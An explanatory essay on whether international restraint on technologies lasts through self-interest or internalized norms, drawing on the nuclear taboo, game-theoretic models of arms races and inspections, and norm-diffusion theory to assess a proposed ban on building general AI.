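# Norms and taboos as a source of lasting restraint on technology, and whether one could form against building general AI

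## The question and the terms it needs

Governments usually adopt weapons and technologies that would serve them, but occasionally they refrain, sometimes for decades, from acquiring or using one that works and is within their reach. Scholars of international relations disagree about why such restraint lasts. Some think it lasts only while it serves a government's interests, and others think it can become a matter of right and wrong. The disagreement bears on a recent proposal that governments forbid anyone to build AI systems that match or surpass people at mental work in general.

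Nuclear weapons are the standard case. In the 1950s senior American officials expected them to become ordinary weapons, and Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, quotes three of them. Lieutenant General James Gavin, who promoted small nuclear weapons for battlefield use, wrote in 1958 that they would become conventional because of their cost, their effect on enemy weapons and their ease of handling. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, accepted "the ultimate inevitability" of this. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. Past experience with new weapons seemed to support them, and the bomb carried no stigma at first. About 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of its use against Japan.

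The officials were right that the weapons would spread through the arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union amassed more than 30,000 strategic nuclear weapons between them (Goddard and Larkin 2025, *Nuclear Shibboleths*), and leaders discussed using them in Korea, Berlin and Cuba. But nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki. Perhaps using them was never to anyone's advantage, or perhaps people came to see it as wrong. Both explanations fit much of the same record, which is a large part of why the subject is difficult.

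### Payoffs and self-enforcing agreements

A payoff is what an actor gains or loses from an outcome, measured by the actor's own interests, of which money is only one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that applies game theory to AI, takes the interests of states to be mainly survival, prosperity and position in the international system.

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps, without an outside enforcer, because breaking it would leave that party worse off. In *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, Telser (1987) explains that the parties themselves judge whether someone has broken the terms, and their only remedy is to end the agreement. A party tempted to cheat therefore compares what it would gain with the future benefits it would lose once the other side found out and withdrew. Agreements between great powers come close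 to this, since no court or police force can compel a great power to keep its word. Telser opens with a passage from Machiavelli, who advises a prudent ruler not to keep a promise when doing so would harm him and his reasons for making it no longer apply.

An arrangement of this sort can hold without anyone feeling a sense of duty. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Once both are in one shop, neither gains by leaving, even the one who prefers the other shop. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing course alone. The arrangement ends if either friend stops caring about company.

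### Norms, taboos and bans

A norm is a shared standard of right or wrong conduct for a given kind of actor, such as parents, doctors or states. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, use the word "oughtness" for what sets norms apart from other rules. People disapprove of someone who breaks a norm, but they may only think someone unwise for making a bad bargain. Nobody can observe an "ought" directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for it in the justifications people offer. For example, the United States kept using land mines in South Korea, but its officials explained why they felt compelled to, which they would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against the mines.

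A norm can exist while an actor breaks it, and conduct that fits a norm does not prove that the norm exists. Tannenwald likewise says that the nuclear taboo is the belief about non-use, not the non-use itself. Eighty years without a nuclear attack do not by themselves show that a norm contributed. A norm also need not be good. Slavery depended on the belief, among slaveholders and many others, that it was proper.

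A ban is different from a norm. Carnegie Endowment (2017) complained that policy discussions and press coverage often use the word "norm" for policy instruments that are not norms. A government can sign a treaty without thinking that what it forbids is wrong. A norm can also exist without a law. Tannenwald (2005) called the nuclear taboo a de facto prohibition because the United States and other nuclear powers had consistently voted against United Nations resolutions declaring nuclear use illegal. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found nuclear use "generally" unlawful but could not decide whether this held for a state defending its survival. Since Tannenwald wrote, 122 states have supported a treaty that declares all nuclear weapons illegal, but none of the nuclear-armed states were among them.

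A taboo is an especially strong norm against something that people see as dangerous and treat as "not done". Someone who respects an ordinary norm may still consider breaking it and decide against it, but with a taboo even the proposal seems out of place. Tannenwald adds that people expect awful or uncertain consequences if someone violates a taboo. The nuclear taboo is also a bright line, a boundary so clear that everyone can tell whether an actor has crossed it. Psychologists study something similar in individuals, called protected or sacred values, which people say they will not trade for money or other ordinary benefits.

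Internalization is the process by which an actor comes to follow a norm without weighing gains and penalties. Finnemore and Sikkink place it at the end of a norm's development, after norm entrepreneurs (people or groups who campaign for a new norm) have won over enough states for the others to follow. Conformity is then almost automatic. Few people now discuss whether women should vote or whether slavery is useful. This makes internalized norms powerful but also hard to study, because actors who never consider breaking a norm leave no record of having considered it. If the minutes of a meeting don't mention an option, a historian cannot tell from that alone whether the people present found it unthinkable or simply useless.

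### The two logics of action

March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, distinguish two ways people make decisions. An actor can follow a logic of consequences and choose by expected results, or follow a logic of appropriateness and choose by what someone in its position ought to do.

A parent who has to collect a child from day care by closing time would like another half hour at work. Under the logic of consequences, the parent asks what being late would bring, such as finished work, an annoyed teacher and perhaps a charge. Under the logic of appropriateness, the parent asks three questions, which March posed in a 1994 book and Managing Research Library's *decision making as rule following* lists: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does such a person do in a situation such as this? A considerate parent does not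 keep a teacher waiting, and does not weigh this against the extra half hour at work. Olsen and March (2004) write in *The logic of appropriateness* that people follow such rules because they see them as "natural, rightful, expected, and legitimate". Elster points out in *Social Norms* that the difference also appears in grammar. Rational advice has the form "If you want to achieve Y, do X", while the simplest norm is just "Do X" or "Don't do X".

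Gneezy and Rustichini tested the day-care case in *A Fine Is a Price* by introducing a fine for late parents in a group of day-care centres. If parents had only been weighing costs, the fine should have made them more punctual. Instead, the number of late parents rose significantly, and it did not fall after the fine was removed. One reading, suggested by the title, is that parents had treated punctuality as an obligation and now treated lateness as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini more cautiously suggest that a penalty may change the information people have about their situation. Fines may not have this effect everywhere.

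Most real decisions mix the two logics, as March and Olsen insist, and they report several opinions about how. Some scholars think the clearer logic prevails, so a state that knows what it would gain but is unsure what its role requires will calculate, while one that is sure of its role but cannot foresee the results will follow the rule. Others think one logic settles the main lines of a decision and the other settles the details, though they disagree about which does which.

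The most interesting suggestion about how prohibitions come to last is that actors enter an arrangement for advantage, grow used to its rules with experience, come to see those rules as part of who they are, and pass them on to their successors. If this happens among states, a bargain can become a norm.

People who explain restraint by calculation can always describe a rule as a way to avoid the trouble of calculating, and people who explain it by rules can describe calculation as one more rule, suited to certain occasions. No example will settle the matter between people who argue this way. Cases in which breaking a prohibition became advantageous are more useful, because a state that only calculates should then behave differently from one that has internalized the norm.

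### Using, possessing and making

A prohibition can cover using a thing, possessing it or making it. The nuclear taboo covers only use, and only first use. It leaves the nuclear powers free to own the weapons, improve them and openly prepare to fire them, and Tannenwald concedes that this makes it unlike many other taboos. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 covers acquisition and possession. It bars the great majority of states from having the weapons but allows five (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) to keep theirs pending complete disarmament. The taboo on use developed during one of the largest programmes of weapons manufacture in history.

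Using a technology differs from making it in ways that matter for restraint. A nuclear attack is sudden and public, and it has victims. Making something can take years inside a closed building, may hurt nobody in the meantime, and can be done by people who sincerely intend never to use it. A ban on general AI would forbid making it, because supporters of a ban fear that people could lose control of such a system once it exists and runs. They think a rule that covered only its use would come too late. The long record of nuclear non-use is therefore evidence about a different kind of restraint, and it is unclear how much of it applies to general AI.

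### Which AI, and for how long

General AI means an AI system able to do most of the mental work that people do, across fields. Superintelligence means one far better than people at nearly all mental work. Roussel and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains, and they add that no definition is generally agreed on. Neither term has a boundary nearly as clear as the one between a nuclear explosion and a conventional one.

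Some proposed bans cover only superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Read literally, it would let a company build a system that matched people at most mental work, provided the company stopped there. The moratorium that Roussel and colleagues analyse also concerns only superintelligence. Two of the preprint's seven authors list the institute among their affiliations. An earlier open letter from the institute, in March 2023, called instead for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had just released.

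A prohibition on general AI would apply at a lower level of capability than the *Statement*, so those who kept it would give up whatever human-level systems could earn or discover, as well as the more speculative benefits of superintelligence. An argument that states could agree to forgo superintelligence does not by itself show that they could agree to forgo general AI.

How long a prohibition must last matters as much as what it covers. The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, which can survive if incentives stay roughly the same for that long. The 2025 *Statement* sets conditions for lifting its prohibition but no date, and a permanent ban would have neither. Over an open-ended period, the incentive to break a ban is bound to change. Computing may become cheaper, a rival may pull ahead, a war may make any advantage urgent, or engineers may come to believe they can control what they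 build.

Roussel and colleagues argue from self-interest alone that a moratorium on superintelligence could be stable if states think losing control would be bad enough compared with the advantage of winning. They also present evidence that the perceived harm is growing. It could shrink again, though, and a state held back only by this comparison will start building once the comparison favours it. A ban with no end date therefore needs either self-interest that keeps favouring restraint or a reason for restraint that does not depend on self-interest.

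There are three main views on whether states ever hold back for reasons other than self-interest. On the rationalist view, states hold back only while it serves their interests, and an agreement between them lasts as long as each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. On the normative view, which Tannenwald defends in the nuclear case, states can come to see an act as wrong for states like themselves and may then refuse a gain they would once have taken. On the contestation view, which Goddard and Larkin defend, people keep disputing what a norm means, when it applies and which norm takes precedence, so even a strong norm can change its content or lose its force.

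## The view that restraint lasts only while it pays

The strongest case for the rationalist view rests on a simple game. It shows how rivals with an obvious temptation to cheat can still keep their word for decades, and when they will stop.

### Two rivals and a promise

Suppose two states agree not to build a weapon. Each receives a payoff R in every year that both keep the agreement, and P in every year that both build. If only one builds, it receives T, the temptation, and the other receives S. If T > R > P > S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When it is played only once, each state does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and receive P, although both would have preferred R.

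Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose each state starts by keeping the agreement but will build for ever once the other has built. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. An impatient government has a low d, and so does one that doubts the relationship will last. Keeping the agreement brings R every year, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Breaking it brings T once and P in every later year, which adds up to T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good when

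R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d), which simplifies to **d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**.

S drops out, because a state that is thinking of cheating does not expect to be the one left behind.

Let R be 3 and P be 1. If T is 5, restraint holds when d is at least 0.5. If T is 9, d must be at least 0.75, and if T is 21, it must be at least 0.9. A government with a d of 0.8 would therefore keep the agreement if T were 5 or 9 but break it if T rose above 11, even if the government had become no greedier or more hostile.

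Every d below 1 has a tipping point of this kind, but it rises if joint building becomes more frightening. If P were −9 instead of 1, because an arms race was likely to end in disaster, the same government would keep to the agreement until T passed 51. Fear of an arms race can thus protect an agreement against very large temptations, so rationalists see no need to appeal to morality to explain why some prohibitions survive them.

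But this calculation applies only if each state notices a breach within a year. If a state that cheats can build in secret for three years, it collects T three times before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes d³ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With T at 5, the government now needs a d of about 0.79 instead of 0.5. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on failures of coordination, argues that AI development does not meet the conditions for cooperation through repetition, which he lists as patience, endless repetition and actions that everyone can observe. The theory doesn't require endless repetition, only a game with no known end. But if the first state to build superintelligence would gain permanent dominance, its rival would have no later round in which to punish it.

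The punishment also has to be carried out. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on opponents' violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. A cheat who can count on this receives T every year, so it will not be deterred however patient it is. The complaint also poses a problem for rationalists, because a government that acted only on calculations of its own interest would have little reason to stay in a bargain its rival had abandoned.

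Finally, both sides have to prefer joint restraint to joint building, which is not certain with AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each round gives each player 1 point if both develop safely and 2 if both develop unsafely. Without a risk of catastrophe, the players would have no reason to agree on restraint. Over the whole game, two safe players expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Joint restraint is better only when the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent.

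### A moratorium on superintelligence

Rationalists usually reach a pessimistic conclusion about AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for example, defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone falls behind at once, while the danger from a badly controlled system comes later, so every state cuts safety to the minimum. Roussel and colleagues also assume self-interested states, but allow losing control of AI to be worse than losing the race.

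Their game has two players, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once whether to race or to pause. With no later rounds there is no punishment, so any restraint has to come from the danger itself. Four quantities decide the outcome:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in such things as computing power and research. At 0 the two are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 1 − W.
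- The cost of lost control, C, uses the same scale, so a C of 2 means a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good. Both states suffer it, whoever caused it.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and by whom superintelligence can be built. When it is near 0, even a small lead makes victory certain.

If both states choose the same course, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), or one half when the states are equal. A state that races gains speed relative to one that pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of what it has built. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. The 15 percent figure is a rough guess about an unprecedented event, and they acknowledge significant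 uncertainty in the studies behind it.

The appendix derives how large C must be before a state prefers to pause. Let s be the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), let B be (1 − s)/σ, which represents the speed gained by racing, and let L be the state's chance of losing if both choose the same course. Then a state pauses

- if its rival also pauses, when C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1 (the cooperation threshold);
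- even if its rival races, when C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1 (the unilateral threshold).

For two equal states, the formulas give these values:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.59, a world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If C is above 8.86, both pause whatever they expect of each other, which is Safe Harmony. Between those values is Trust, where each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race, so joint pausing and joint racing are both stable. The remaining world, Subversion, occurs only when one state is clearly ahead. With a gap of 0.2 and the same uncertainty, the frontrunner would win an even contest 88 percent of the time, and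 it pauses whatever it expects of the laggard once C reaches 1.35. The laggard sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing until C reaches 3.56.

This answers the claim that self-interest always favours racing. Its weakness is that C is a ratio of how bad losing control would be to how good a safe win would be, so it falls when the expected benefits of winning rise. Suppose two equal governments think losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good. They can sustain a joint pause, since their C of 2 is above 1.59. If the expected profits and military benefits of superintelligence then double while the catastrophe looks no worse, C falls to 1 and both race.

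A more dangerous race would make a cautious government more willing to pause with its rival but much less willing to pause alone. If the risk of losing control rises from 15 to 30 percent, the cooperation threshold in the top row falls to 0.58, but the unilateral threshold rises to about 21, because in this model a state that takes more risk also gains more speed.

The "moratorium" in this game is a slower, safer route to superintelligence, and both states count the benefits of superintelligence when they decide. If both pause, one still wins safely and the other receives the payoff for a safe loss. A lasting prohibition would remove the safe win, and the formulas do not cover that case. Roussel and colleagues also note that a more realistic game would unfold over time, and they expect pausing to be rational only until a state would gain more from getting ahead than from further safety work.

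### Norms as shared expectations

In the Trust world, the states' interests alone do not determine what they will do. Their choices also depend on what they expect each other to do, and rationalists use this to explain norms.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, introduced the idea of a focal point, an outcome on which people converge without communicating because it stands out. When he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't arrange a place, many chose Grand Central Station. His Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), applies similar reasoning to nuclear weapons, though it does not use the term. It observes that by about 1960 the smallest nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so a small one, judged by its effects, should have been acceptable. But once armies used small nuclear weapons,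 they would have no obvious place to stop, whereas "no nuclear weapons" is a line that everyone can see.

Lines of this kind can form between enemies in the middle of a war. Schelling recounts that in the Korean War the United States never bombed airbases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea. Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria kept to the rule by touching down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. The landings made the bombing no more humane, but they kept the war inside a boundary that both sides recognised.

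Schelling also suggests why such a line might grow stronger. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used the atom against another. Schelling reads this as an investment that any new use would destroy, so a country that crosses the line loses more with every year that nobody has crossed it. He warns, though, that the convention is "not guaranteed to survive", and that officials who dislike it may look for a harmless occasion to break it. Beyond these calculations, he also writes of a curse and of revulsion, and says that for many people the difference between nuclear and other weapons was an axiom that needed no argument. Tannenwald disputes that a focal point can explain these attitudes.

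In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, the political scientist James Morrow (2009) develops the idea into a theory of law. He argues that a rule works when the parties share an expectation about how everyone will behave, which he calls a common conjecture, and when following the rule is each party's best reply to the others. A treaty helps by making the expectation public. It fails if a state openly rejects the expectation, or if the rule requires conduct that is not in the parties' interest. He thinks realists have noticed only the interests, while constructivists (scholars who hold that shared ideas shape what states want) have noticed only the expectations.

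Morrow tests the theory on the wars of the twentieth century. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* he finds that states comply mainly through reciprocity, and that this works better when both sides have ratified the treaty. His later book, *Order within Anarchy*, adds that violations tend to come early in a war and that compliance is worse where individual soldiers have more scope to break the rules. In a review of the book, Chilton calls Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War the clearest illustration. Germany and the western Allies had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners of war but the Soviet Union had not, and German forces treated western prisoners far better than Soviet ones. The contrast fits the theory, but Nazi racial doctrine would also explain it, so the statistical pattern across many wars is better evidence.

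### Why agreements are rare and may expire

If restraint benefits states so much, the rationalist has to explain why they so seldom agree to it. Fear of secret cheating only partly explains this, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the inspections themselves are the obstacle. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their government win a war. Two states cannot make a deal when no level of access is both revealing enough for one and safe enough for the other.

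In their model, states could always reach an agreement if inspection revealed nothing of military value, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state whose rival cheated would be no worse off than if it had never signed, and until then both would save the cost of arming.

Their cases show this trade-off. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in plain view, so spies and newspapers could keep count. They reached no agreement on aircraft, partly because a factory making civil aeroplanes could soon make bombers and because Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed how poorly armed it was. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that inspections of his palaces and security service would help the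 United States overthrow him. The superpowers did accept inspections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after American negotiators designed a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without exposing the details of permitted ones.

AI looks more like aircraft than battleships, because the same data centre can serve customers and train a forbidden system, and it may hold commercial and military secrets. A technical device like the missile sensor could ease the problem, as could a monitor that both sides trusted to report only violations.

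Even an agreement with good inspections may last only a limited time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading AI power and a follower six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a follower that cheats could reach the frozen frontier. Catching up would take 12 months at the start, which gives the leader time to notice and respond, but less than six after two years. Deterring the follower therefore takes more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start.

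These dates follow from invented payoffs and a scenario about AI progress, so they are not a forecast. But they show how a bargain can fail even if both parties stay honest and keep the same aims. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Including the secrets it might expose, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle, would shorten the agreement further.

### Who decides how bad a catastrophe would be?

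Roussel and colleagues accept that governments act on the perceived harm of losing control, since nobody knows the real harm. As evidence that the perceived harm is rising, they cite open letters, polls and official measures, including President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. Persuasion clearly contributed to this rise. It can also work in the other direction, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A critic can therefore object that the rationalist leaves out an important part of the explanation. If campaigners can change the perception that decides whether states race, then restraint depends on their success in changing minds.

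This view can easily accommodate part of the objection. A government that learns a reactor design is more dangerous than it had thought will stop building such reactors, even if its values have not changed. Similarly, scientists who persuade a government that superintelligence would escape control change its beliefs about the consequences, and it weighs those consequences the same way as before.

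In the model, persuasion in one country may also achieve very little. Suppose a campaign convinces one of the two equal states in the top row of the table that C is 3, while the other still believes it is 1. The unconvinced state races regardless. The convinced state would pause if its rival did, but 3 is far below the 8.86 at which it would pause alone, so both race. Reassuring the convinced state about its rival would not help, because the rival does intend to race. Morrow argues more generally, against constructivists, that shared ideas can help states choose among stable arrangements but cannot make every arrangement stable.

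The harder part of the objection concerns what counts as a payoff. Morrow criticises scholars who infer a norm from how states behave and then use the norm to explain that behaviour. Rationalists can make the same mistake if they infer C from a government's decision to pause. And if they include a moral cost in the payoff from building, almost any act of restraint will look like calculation. To avoid this, they need to estimate the payoffs before they know what the government did. Roussel and colleagues don't estimate how any actual government values the loss of control, so their formulas cannot yet show which of the four worlds the United States and China are in.

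## The view that restraint can become part of how states see themselves

Rationalists take a state's aims as given and ask how it will pursue them, while constructivists ask where the aims came from and think a norm can change them. On the constructivists' account, a government may at first treat a prohibition as an outside constraint, a disadvantage to weigh against the gain, and later come to see it as part of what kind of state it leads. Tannenwald writes that for rationalists a norm changes incentives, while for constructivists it also transforms "the identity and interests of the actors themselves".

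Constructivists accept that states calculate, but doubt that calculation is enough to explain their restraint. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, starts from cases in which a nuclear power did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. For about ten years after 1945, the United States had either the only nuclear weapons or an overwhelming lead. Neither Britain in the 1982 Falklands War nor the Soviet Union in its failed war in Afghanistan used a nuclear weapon. She claims that the taboo is needed to explain the whole pattern, but not that it is the only cause of non-use or even explains most of it. Her argument would fail if military and political disadvantages were enough to explain every case.

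### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages (emergence, cascade and internalization) because they think people follow it for different reasons in each.

In the first stage, a few campaigners try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. Commanders at the time treated captured doctors as spoils of war. Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that they could spare medical staff and the wounded and still win. Campaigners often have to rename a practice before others will see it as wrong. Opponents of "female circumcision" had little success until they called it mutilation and presented it as violence against women. Some campaigners also have to behave badly by the standards of their day, as the suffragettes did when they broke the windows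 of government buildings.

Most campaigns fail, but a successful one reaches a tipping point, after which other states follow quickly. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Campaigners for women's suffrage met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, but it took until 1930 for twenty states, roughly a third of those that then existed, to give women the vote. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Every country that gave women the vote before 1930 did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, while afterwards countries did so without such pressure. The ban on land mines spread much faster, with 60 states supporting it by May 1997 and 124 signing the treaty that December.

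Some states matter more than others to a norm's success. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, so France and Britain, which made land mines, were critical to the ban, while a country without mines was not. Moral standing also helps, as when South Africa under Nelson Mandela influenced much of Africa. The norm spread even though the United States did not join the ban. The political scientist Petrova argues from the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions that a norm can take off *because* great powers oppose it.

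The one-third figure describes past successes and is a poor guide to new cases. Finnemore and Sikkink call their hypotheses tentative and say nobody has yet explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. Many people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but the movement against alcohol never reached a tipping point.

During the second stage, the cascade, a government may adopt a norm it does not believe in. Finnemore and Sikkink list three motives: governments want legitimacy, partly because their own citizens compare them with other governments; they want to belong; and their leaders want others to think well of them, and to think well of themselves. A rationalist could accept all of these as payoffs. Finnemore and Sikkink would not object much, since they reject the idea that norms and rationality are opposites. They describe campaigners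 as people who calculate skillfully how to change what others want.

Rationalists' doubts are about the third stage, internalization. Finnemore and Sikkink think that much of it comes from professional training and habit. Doctors learn to value life above other things, and a ministry that hires doctors takes on some of their priorities. Officials who work together on technical tasks may come to trust one another without intending to. But the research behind the argument about esteem is on individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that it is hard to generalise from them to states.

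### What a norm does once it exists

Tannenwald distinguishes three effects that a single norm can have. A *regulative* effect restrains an activity people would do anyway, as a speed limit restrains driving. The nuclear taboo has this effect when it stops a government from using nuclear weapons first.

A *constitutive* effect creates a category or a role, as the rules of chess create checkmate. The nuclear taboo helped create the category of "weapons of mass destruction", separate from "conventional" weapons that armies may use without special justification. It also became part of what people mean by a civilised state. When people said during the 1991 Gulf War that "only a barbarian would use nuclear weapons", they were describing what sort of country theirs was as well as what it should do.

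A taboo can also have a *permissive* effect, usually unintended, when its focus on one kind of weapon makes others look acceptable. The nuclear taboo applies to attacks like the bombing of Hiroshima, which killed 70,000 to 80,000 people immediately, but not to attacks like the firebombing of Tokyo on 10 March 1945, which killed between 80,000 and 100,000.

Rationalists can easily treat the regulative effect as a disadvantage that a government weighs. The constitutive effect is harder for them to explain, because it influences which options a government considers before it starts weighing them.

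### How the bomb became different

A large majority of Americans approved of the atomic bombings in 1945 and saw the bomb as a continuation of the bombing of Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo. But the war had also set a precedent for restraint, since armies that had used poison gas in the First World War largely did not use it in the Second. In June 1945 the Franck report, written by a group of atomic scientists, suggested that the bomb might also go largely unused because public opinion would disapprove.

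American officials worried about this comparison once reports of radiation deaths began to arrive from Japan. The War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, tried to play down radiation sickness. It was therefore still unclear which precedent would prevail. Tannenwald traces the outcome to four pathways: leaders' conscience, states' use of stigma against rivals, public pressure, and repeated non-use that came to be seen as an obligation.

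The first was the conscience of individual leaders. On 10 August 1945, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, President Truman ordered a halt to atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs and put them under a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. Only the president could order their use. He explained that the bomb was "used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people" and had to be treated differently from rifles and cannon. His legacy was mixed, because he also began an immense nuclear build-up. Tannenwald thinks that if Eisenhower had been president first, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

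Meanwhile the United Nations gave the distinction a name, "weapons of mass destruction". The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, called for the elimination of atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, drafted that phrase and later wrote that he had mainly meant biological weapons. In August 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosives, radioactive materials, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. This put the bomb in the same class as poison gas, which states had already banned.

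The second pathway was power politics. In the 1940s and 1950s the Soviet Union repeatedly proposed banning the use of nuclear weapons while building its own. A ban would have hurt the Western allies more, because they relied more on the bomb and the Soviet Union had the larger conventional army. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched the Stockholm petition to prohibit nuclear weapons, and by Tannenwald's account 500 million people signed it. Washington dismissed such moves as propaganda, which they partly were. But they appealed to many people who had no wish to help Moscow, and both superpowers felt obliged to attend disarmament talks to keep up appearances.

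Public pressure, the third pathway, grew after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1954. The tests spread radioactive fallout, and scientists had already found strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in milk products. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain and similar groups elsewhere held protests, and the physician Albert Schweitzer appealed by radio for an end to testing. In Tannenwald's view, one of their main achievements was to persuade many people that the weapon was an insidious poison and not just a very large explosive. From the mid-1950s, a majority of Americans told pollsters that their country should not use nuclear weapons first.

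In 1953 the US State Department wanted to "reduce the moral stigma" of atomic weapons, and Dulles told the National Security Council that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". That October the council approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Dulles argued in public that smaller bombs need not cause vast destruction, and officials spread propaganda, some of it knowingly false, and suppressed information about radiation. By the end of the decade the campaign had failed. Eisenhower conceded to Dulles in 1958 that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed their policy. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing that year and banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963.

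The fourth pathway was repetition. Governments left nuclear weapons unused in one crisis after another, sometimes because they feared retaliation, sometimes because they had too few bombs or were not ready, and sometimes by chance. Non-use became a convention, and Tannenwald argues that the convention became an obligation, much as long practice can create a duty in customary international law.

Repetition alone is the least convincing of the four pathways. Many habits never become duties, and Tannenwald does not identify what turns the habit of not using nuclear weapons into one. Repetition probably needed the other pathways. Because campaigners and diplomats kept saying that non-use was right, people could read each crisis that passed without a nuclear strike as evidence of a rule.

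From the 1960s governments wrote parts of this rule down. In 1967 the United States accepted its first legal limit on using nuclear weapons by joining a treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone. In 1978 it promised not to use them against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Americans' approval of the 1945 bombings also fell, to slightly more than half by 1994, although Tannenwald notes that declining racism towards the Japanese may explain part of the change.

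### What counts as evidence of a taboo

Tannenwald looks for evidence of the taboo in discourse, institutions and behaviour. Discourse includes opinion polls, diplomatic statements, UN resolutions and the private moral concerns of decision-makers. Institutions are the treaties and agreements that narrow the circumstances in which a government could defend using nuclear weapons. Behaviour means policies that gave the weapons a smaller role, such as removing them from the American army and marines and building up conventional alternatives. She does not count non-use itself, because that would make the argument circular in the way Morrow complains of.

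Behaviour is the weakest evidence of a taboo, as Tannenwald largely recognises. A government that feared only Soviet retaliation would also have wanted conventional alternatives once the Soviet arsenal caught up. Treaties have the same problem, because a self-interested state may sign one to make expectations clear. Tannenwald's case therefore rests mostly on discourse, and she sets out what each theory predicts. If only material consequences mattered, the records of secret meetings should show officials discussing targets, stockpiles, escalation and expense. If a taboo mattered, the records should also contain what she calls "taboo talk". Officials may weigh the taboo as one drawback of using the weapon, or they may say that using it is simply wrong and that "we just don't do things like this".

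She also traces how the burden of proof shifted. In 1945 it lay on the few officials who had doubts about using the bomb, but it later moved to anyone who proposed using one.

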